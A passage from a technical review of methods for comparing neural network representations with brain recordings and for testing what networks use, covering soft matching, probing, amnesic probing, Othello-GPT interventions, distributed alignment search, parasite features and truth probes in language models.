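Another way to restrict the comparison is to pair each unit in a network with a single neuron in the brain. This rules out remixing altogether, so in the apple example a colour unit could only match a neuron that responds to colour. But even two human brains can't be matched exactly this way, because one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's.

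Soft matching relaxes the rule so that populations of different sizes can be compared. It finds the table of shares $T_{ij}$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ in one system and unit $j$ in the other. With $N_X$ units in the first system and $N_Y$ in the second, each unit in the first has a total share of $1/N_X$ to give and each unit in the second receives $1/N_Y$. If there are two units on one side and three on the other, each of the two might give a third to a partner of its own and a sixth to the remaining unit.

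It may seem that stricter matching must be better at telling systems apart. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* disputes this. A good method has to recognise the same brain area in two animals as well as separate different areas, and a method that is too strict fails at the first task. The study measures both with

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different animals and $b$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict method might give 0.7 and 0.9, because it finds almost everything dissimilar, and then the score is only 0.22.

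### Maps that relate one animal to another

To solve this problem, the researchers look for the strictest class of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same class to compare a model with a brain. If the model needs a more flexible map than another animal does, the model is not a typical member of the animal population.

One study simulated "animals" by training copies of one network from different random weights. Linear maps predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well, especially in the middle layers. But the weighted sums that units compute before applying their nonlinear function were almost perfectly linearly related between copies. The nonlinear function disrupted this relationship at every layer, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. The study therefore built a map that undoes the nonlinear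 function, applies a linear map and reapplies the function. This map predicted activations about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and it told layers apart better than linear regression or soft matching did.

On recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this map also predicted one mouse's recordings from those of other mice better than linear regression did. On human fMRI, ridge regression did best. The map had no advantage there, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons. Soft matching predicted least accurately in all three populations, and it distinguished areas or layers less well than ridge regression did.

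The study fits its maps in both directions. On the human data, ridge regression from model to brain barely separated networks with a brain-like spatial layout from networks without one, while regression from brain to model clearly favoured the brain-like layout. Mapping from brain to model penalises features that the brain lacks. But electrodes and scanners record only part of a brain's activity, so a feature that seems to be missing from the brain may only be missing from the recordings.

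The study's conclusion that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting well and identifying the right mechanism need not contradict Avitan and Golan, because the two studies test different things. The score $s$ measures whether a method can tell brain areas or layers apart. Avitan and Golan tested whether a method can tell vision networks apart after fitting each to the same people. Brain areas or layers may differ far more than two good vision networks do, so a linear map could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

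### Relations between brain regions

Researchers can also check a model's match with one brain region against its match with others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. By ordinary scores, several quite different models were statistically equivalent to the best one in most regions. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's responses did.

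By this measure, the models would pass the NeuroAI Turing Test. The passing score is low, though, because one person's scan is a noisy predictor, while a model's activations have no measurement noise. The brain-to-brain score was substantially higher when Höfling and colleagues first averaged the scans of the other nine people.

Höfling and colleagues then looked at each region's profile of scores across all regions. One person's V1 resembles another person's V1 most, neighbouring regions less, and more distant regions to a different degree. These profiles were very similar from person to person and different for each region. For a model, they took the layer that best matched a region such as V1 and compared its profile with the human profile for that region. They mostly used similarity matrices for this because the regression scores had already reached their limit.

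All the models fell short of the agreement between people. V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on video without labels, had the highest overall scores but matched the profiles of most regions poorly. Requiring a model to do well on both measures greatly reduced the number of candidates for most regions and excluded V-JEPA 2 from most regions.

Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish models that are useful for predicting a region from models that compute what the region computes. They suggest that a good model of V1 shouldn't be able to predict higher visual areas linearly, because those areas contain more complex features. Their test captures this only partly, because it compares profiles by correlation, which ignores how steep they are. A human profile of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 over three regions correlates at 0.97 with a model profile of 1, 0.95 and 0.9, although the model's values barely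 differ between regions. Brain profiles may also agree with each other partly because fMRI blurs the signals of neighbouring regions in everyone, which doesn't happen in a model.

### Which parts of the response a model recovers

An average score over voxels can also hide differences within a single region. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, ask which dimensions of the brain's response a model predicts. They used fMRI recordings from early and intermediate visual areas, V1 to V4, in eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times.

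They first split the repetitions in half, predicted one half from the other, and looked for patterns across voxels that recurred in the predictions. Each pattern is a direction in the space of voxel responses, with a weight that measures how reliably it recurs. The first three directions had 88.6% of the total weight on average, so most of the reproducible response varied along far fewer directions than there were voxels.

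Next, they predicted the same voxels from another person's brain or from a model, and calculated how much of each direction lay within the space the predictions covered. A value of 1 means the direction lies entirely inside that space, and 0 means it lies entirely outside. If three directions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a model covers them by 1, 0.5 and 0, its overall coverage is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75.

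Other people's brains covered 0.959 of the first direction and 0.868 of the weighted total across ten directions. Some trained networks had nearly the same prediction accuracy as untrained networks of the same architecture but recovered different directions. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference.

Nakamura and colleagues say that coverage has to be read together with accuracy. A direction counts as covered if the predictions vary along it, even when they vary at the wrong times. The analysis also doesn't identify what the directions represent, so a model could recover all the leading ones only because they reflect contrast or brightness.

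### Choosing a map for the question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of map should depend on the researcher's goal. Any map that works on new data can show whether a brain region contains information about a stimulus, or whether a scan can predict a disease. Such a map is also good enough for simulating brain responses, which lets researchers try out experiments on a computer before running them on people. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if 20 networks are indistinguishable after fitting, as long as their predictions are accurate.

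Comparing models calls for tighter limits on the map. Interpreting individual weights requires a linear map from features with clear meanings, such as "faces" or "vertical lines", and preferably only a few of them. Even then, correlated features and ridge penalties make the weights hard to interpret. Much of the dispute over brain scores comes from using prediction methods to answer questions about mechanism.

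Ivanova and colleagues compare three ways to measure a map's complexity. Counting weights is easy, but it gives the same complexity to a map that uses three features and one that uses 500 if both had the same features available. Description length, which Voita and Titov applied to probes, handles this better but requires a choice of coding scheme. The third measure is the number of training examples a map needs to reach a given accuracy, which works for any kind of map.

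If two models predict equally well, the one that needs the simpler map may be the better match. In Avitan and Golan's comparison, VGG19 predicted 55.7% of human choices with a full matrix, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels predicted 55.6%. Fitting changed VGG19's geometry by 0.34 and the ResNet-50's by 0.49, so VGG19 was closer to people before fitting. It was also more accurate without fitting, at 46.8% compared with 43.6%.

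## Testing whether the network uses what the map reads

A map can predict well on new stimuli and beat every baseline even if the network doesn't use the information the map reads. Interventions give stronger evidence of use than a readout, because they change activations inside the running network and measure how its output changes. But many interventions also rely on a fitted map, and a flexible enough map can pass the test even on a network that can't do the task.

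### Information that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which one property was useless and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. They trained a comparison network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, and repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

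The table shows how well probes with one hidden layer recovered each property from one of the architectures. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Property | Mixed training data | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Memorising words can't explain this, because the words that carried each property differed between the probe's training and test sentences. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another model had learned from ordinary text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two networks.

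The parser that sorted the sentences matched the benchmark's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense data. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an artificial language of strings made from the letters a and b. One string "implies" another if both begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it. Untrained networks also preserve much of their input, and training puts little pressure on a large network to discard information the task doesn't require.

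### Removing a direction

If a network uses a property, removing the property from its activations should harm its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea. For a probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, removing its direction from the activations $h$ means computing

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w .$$

In the earlier toy network, the probe for animals and tools relied only on unit 1. Removing the probe's direction sets unit 1 to zero for every word, so dog and hammer both become (0, 1), and no map can separate them. A later layer that relied on unit 1 would now make mistakes, while one that relied only on unit 2 would work as before.

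In a real network, other directions usually predict the same property. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one point. They applied this to the 768-dimensional activations from which BERT predicts words. With these activations intact, BERT got 94% of words right. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

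| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right without the property (%) | Words right without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
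| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can succeed on information that the next step doesn't use.

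The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy nearly as much. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger, because random removal left far more of the accuracy intact.

Removing one property can also remove others that accompany it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% with grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had taken out more than intended.

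A network may also use a property in one setting but not in another. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Information about phrase boundaries therefore seems to help slightly when BERT has to rely on context. It may also matter more in earlier layers. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a network could still use information about the property that is encoded nonlinearly.

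### Othello-GPT, from probe to changed move

Editing a property is more informative than removing it, since the researcher can predict what the network should do afterwards. Board games suit this test because the rules determine which moves become legal when a stone changes colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the small network mentioned earlier, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers with 512 activations each. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the team left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all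 possible games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained one. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time on the seventh layer of the trained network, but 26.2% on the same layer of the untrained one. The probe therefore can't have computed the board from the moves by itself, or it would have done well on both networks.

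To test whether the network uses the board, the team edited it as follows:

1. Run the network on a game and read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. Choose one square, such as E6, and decide to turn its stone from white to black.
3. Change the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe classifies E6 as black. Each step is $x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board and $\alpha$ is the step size.
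4. Let the network compute the next layer, make the same change there, and continue to the last layer. A single edit isn't enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white stone and a black stone, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black may play on the empty square, because this traps the white stone between two black ones. If the middle stone turns black, the move traps nothing in that row and becomes illegal unless it traps stones in another direction. A network that uses the board should stop predicting the move if it becomes illegal.

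The edits changed Othello-GPT's predictions in this way, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the board representation plays a causal role. The change in predictions is good evidence for this because the researchers trained the probe only on the true positions of the stones and never adjusted it to produce particular moves.

Their conclusion that the network encodes the board nonlinearly has held up less well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found a linear representation. As the first section described, linear probes succeed when the label is whether a stone belongs to the player about to move.

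The editing experiment could not have revealed this. At any point in a game, changing a white stone to black also changes whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the moves should change in the same way whether the network represents colour or ownership. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses some information without showing which of two closely related concepts that information expresses.

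In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. But it is weaker evidence that the models use this information, because it mainly shows what researchers can read from them.

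### Distributed alignment search

Most tasks have no rules that determine the right output after an edit, so a researcher can write down an algorithm the network might be using and derive the expected output from that. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a framework for deciding when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated system. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed distributed alignment search, a widely used method for causal abstraction, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

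They illustrate the method with a network that computes "and", answering yes only when two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2 .$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them.

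One test of the algorithm uses a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1). Replacing the algorithm's first variable with its value from the source changes the output from no to yes. If $h_1$ held the first variable, copying $h_1$ from the source should have the same effect on the network. But the hidden units become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the network's output is still no.

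Suppose we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is 0.60 and 1.28 in the original units. These add up to 1.88, so the network answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. The original activations contain the variable, spread over both units.

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

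1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with a matrix $R$.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate back.
4. Let the network continue from there and record its output.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm to get the expected output.
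6. Adjust $R$ to make the two outputs agree more often, and repeat with many pairs of inputs. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For $M$ pairs of base inputs $b_m$ and source inputs $s_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(b_m, s_m) = A(b_m, s_m)\right],$$

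where $N(b, s)$ and $A(b, s)$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the network has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first layer of a small trained network, the best rotation reached 100%, while the best result with whole units was 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 50%, which is chance.

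The researchers also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A variable for whether the first word's meaning implies the second's also reached 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split the relevant part of the activations into one piece for each word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The network was storing the two words, and the relation between them existed only in the researchers' description. The same check on the matching task gave chance accuracy, which suggests that the network in that task does store whether a pair matches.

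The rotation is trained directly on the outputs it is supposed to explain, whereas the Othello probe was trained on the board and then had to affect the moves without further training. With enough freedom, the rotation could produce those outputs even in a network that doesn't use the algorithm. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the rotation on random networks, accuracy was no better than chance in small ones but rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the input.

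### A proof that any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when any invertible map may replace the rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that satisfies five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
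3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The match is perfect for all swaps of values that real inputs produce. These conditions are fairly mild, and the paper shows that the second condition almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer with exact arithmetic. Pimentel, a co-author, used the same condition in 2020 to argue that activations contain as much information as the text.

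The first three conditions suggest how such a map could work. Every input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and put its value in one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of the map must return activations that produce the expected output, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map then carries out the whole algorithm, and the rest of the network only turns the result into an output.

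### Matching networks that cannot do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether it can, using reversible neural networks as their nonlinear maps. On the matching task, rotations did much worse in the third layer of the small network than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were stored.

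They then used small networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. These networks don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

The experiments with language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The team looked for this variable in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

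Only models of the two largest sizes tested, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training.

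The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only once training was complete. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map found something the model had learned, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

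### Existence, generalisation and explanation

The paper acknowledges that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. It describes the map in its proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In one of the paper's experiments, the training and test sentences contained different names, and accuracy on the test sentences was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as a probe memorises words in a control task.

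In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard largely accept the new version of this result. They are willing to say a network implements an algorithm whenever some map gives perfect control over it, but they deny that every such claim explains the network's behaviour.

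In their view, a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces, and we explain this by saying that the child checks each pair and compares the results. We would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that works only for the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will handle variations of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

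They also point out that Sutter, Minder and colleagues had difficulty learning some of the maps that the theorem guarantees. This happened only with the algorithm that stores the first object, for which every type of map stayed near 50%. For the other algorithms, training found nearly perfect maps.

Generalisation is a useful test, but researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names changed as well. A researcher who had tested only sentences with familiar names would have accepted the maps. Even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

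Restricting maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, the search may miss a variable that the network uses. Nonlinear maps could find such variables, but researchers have no agreed limit on how complex those maps may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this choice the nonlinear representation dilemma. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a large pretrained language model, which makes the linear assumption more reasonable for now. But nearly everyone who has searched for causal variables has used linear methods, which may partly explain why nobody had found a nonlinear one.

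### When linear interventions mislead

Even a linear map can produce an effect that has little to do with how the network normally works. In a 2024 paper, Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for sentences about animals and −1 for all others, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every sentence, and the network answers yes only if this activation is above 0.5, so it always answers no. If we replace a non-animal sentence's component along the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, with that of an animal sentence, its activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network answers yes. This makes it look as if information about animals controls the answer, although the network never uses that information.

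According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov's group called such effects illusions because they depend on a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't make an intervention misleading. A network may spread a real feature over several directions, including some that the next layer ignores, and a correct swap will change those too. Both papers, which Atticus Geiger co-wrote, accept that the swap changes the output. They disagree about whether using an ignored direction is enough to discredit the result.

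*Parasite Features* argues that the problem is more general. If the inputs form tight, well-separated groups, a linear map can connect any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that changes the output. The two directions can be unrelated, and the network may use both for other purposes. The paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

To demonstrate this, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested an absurd grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but they found a map for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that made the choice of verb depend on the subject's gender. The map was a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

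Their other example is a hypothesis that a researcher might well believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, does the same, then copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map yielded one that worked.

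Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Swapping the supposed carry could change the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. A swap test and a removal test can give opposite results for the same part of a network, so a researcher who ran only the swap test would have reported a carry variable.

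The removal test isn't conclusive either, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The result also doesn't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since the model could represent one nonlinearly.

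## What a shared concept requires beyond a good fit

An intervention can show that a network uses some information, but the network and people may still have different concepts. Many studies of brain prediction ignore this possibility and infer a common mechanism directly from a good prediction score.

### The charge of a logical fallacy

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

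1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, then it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with them.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Researchers have reason to believe only the reverse, that a model which does what people do will correlate with human data. Drawing the same conclusion from the reverse is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

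Guest and Martin reject the first premise because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A clockwork clock and a digital clock can have identical faces and always show the same time, but opening the clockwork one would not reveal how the digital one works.

They also point out that researchers apply the premise in only one direction. Networks are vulnerable to adversarial images. For example, changes too small for people to notice can make a network classify a photo of a panda as a gibbon. If correlating with people meant doing what people do, this failure would show that the network doesn't correlate with people. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs to be modified.

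According to Guest and Martin, the argument still fails if it is treated as an analogy, because an analogy needs facts to support it. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample because all samples consist of the same substance, but we can't do the same for wax because waxes differ in composition. Nobody knows yet whether brains and networks are alike in the way that would justify the analogy.

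### How much a good score should change our minds

Most scientific evidence would fail as a deductive proof. A wet street still makes rain more likely, and a good score can likewise make a common mechanism more likely. The size of the effect depends on how often the same score would occur without a common mechanism. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(R \mid S)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid R)} .$$

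Here $M$ is the hypothesis that the network and the brain share a mechanism, $R$ is the rival hypothesis that they don't, and $S$ is a good score. Suppose we start out 20% confident in $M$, and a network that shares the brain's mechanism would get a good score 95% of the time. The table shows how confident we should be in $M$ after the test.

| How often a rival would get a good score | Confidence in $M$ after a good score | Confidence in $M$ after a poor score |
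|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 5% | 83% | 1% |

Suppose we are 20% confident that a concept is shared. A good score raises our confidence to 83% if a rival explanation would reach that score only 5% of the time, but barely changes it if the rival would do so 90% of the time.

The last column bears on Guest and Martin's complaint about one-sided reasoning. Our confidence before the test has to equal the average of our confidence after each of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a good score would raise our confidence, a poor score must lower it, and a researcher who explains away every poor score can't count the good ones as evidence.

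Baselines show how well a rival would do. In 2021, a neuroscientist might reasonably have thought that a model with no information about language had only a 5% chance of predicting brain responses as well as GPT2-XL. Then OASM, which encodes only which sentences are close in time, matched GPT2-XL under shuffled splits on all three datasets. If the neuroscientist now puts that chance at 90%, the original score supports a confidence of 21% instead of 83%.

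This reply to Guest and Martin has two weaknesses. First, we can estimate the success only of rival explanations that someone has thought of. Guest and Martin note that inference to the best explanation works only if there are good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that the field has any yet. This seems to me a reason to be modestly confident, not to ignore the scores. Second, "shares a mechanism" may mean very little. Brains and networks both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but as Guest and Martin observe, that description fits everything a brain does without explaining any of it.

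### When a match in structure is trivial

Researchers also argue for shared concepts from similarities in structure. If a network's activations for "dog" are close to those for "cat", its activations for "hammer" are close to those for "saw", and brain responses show the same pattern, then the network and the brain seem to organise these concepts alike.

The mathematician Max Newman objected to such arguments in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we are free to choose the relation between them. For example, given four coins worth 1, 2, 5 and 10 pence, we can define "close" so that the 1p coin is close to the 5p coin, the 2p coin is close to the 10p coin, and no other pair is close. The coins then have the same structure as the four words,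 but we have learned nothing about coins.

The usual reply is that researchers choose the relation, such as the distance between activation vectors, before they check whether the structures match. A match can then be very unlikely to occur by chance. Twenty concepts can form ten pairs in 654,729,075 ways, so if a network and a brain both produce the same ten pairs under a relation fixed in advance, chance is a poor explanation. If researchers can choose any relation afterwards, they can make every possible set of pairs match, so the match isn't evidence. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for unrestricted maps, which can fit any algorithm to suitable networks. A fitted linear map is less constrained than a relation fixed in advance, but more constrained than one chosen freely afterwards.

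The relation should also affect what the system does. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes representations as internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and interact in processes that help the system perform a task. If a network mistakes dogs for cats more often than for hammers because its activations for dogs and cats are close, then distance affects its behavior, unlike the invented closeness between coins, which has no effect.

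Even a relation that meets both conditions doesn't establish which concepts are involved. If we swap "dog" with "hammer" and "cat" with "saw", the structure stays the same. Experiments avoid this problem by giving both systems the same stimuli, so the researcher knows which activations the picture of a dog produced. But the two systems may still rely on different features of the dog, as in Dujmović and colleagues' false matches.

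### Harding's criteria for representation

Before we ask whether two systems share a concept, each has to represent it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
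- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A probe with a low enough error on new inputs satisfies the first criterion. The second requires a removal test like Elazar and colleagues', but one that leaves all other information intact. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the property, so Harding requires the removal to reduce how well every plausible, successful probe can extract it. Which probes count as plausible is an open problem, though Harding suggests linear probes and the smallest probes that succeed.

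The third criterion is that activations can represent a word incorrectly. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some activations can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun. The researcher could test this by changing those activations to the ones for a noun and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

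Philosophers disagree about whether to require the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition and a similar use condition, but rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has counterparts to the first two criteria and considers the third redundant for its purposes.

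Errors are especially informative about whether a concept is shared. Suppose some activations are high for "The city of Paris is in France" and also for a false sentence that sounds very likely. The second case is an error if the activations represent truth, but not if they represent how likely a sentence is. Two concepts can agree on every ordinary example and still differ in what counts as a mistake, so a researcher has to test the activations on cases where the concepts disagree.

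Harding's criteria also apply only to a given task and its inputs. A network could meet all three for simple sentences about cities without representing the same property in a conversation. Truth is a demanding test case because people use the concept in both.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In early 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that probes could tell true statements from false ones on topics absent from the probes' training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes, which had three hidden layers, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They tested the rebuilt probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy across three late layers; guessing would be right about half the time.

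| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negated datasets in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that detected truth should have done about equally well on both kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences.

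Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data and linear probes. Their statements followed fixed templates about cities, Spanish words or the sizes of numbers, and many had negated versions. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance.

These data also help test whether such a direction reflects how likely the text is instead of whether it is true. For the original statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", but that word makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore tend to label true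 negated statements as false and false ones as true. Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely word. They report that truth probes transferred between datasets, and that changing the activations made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

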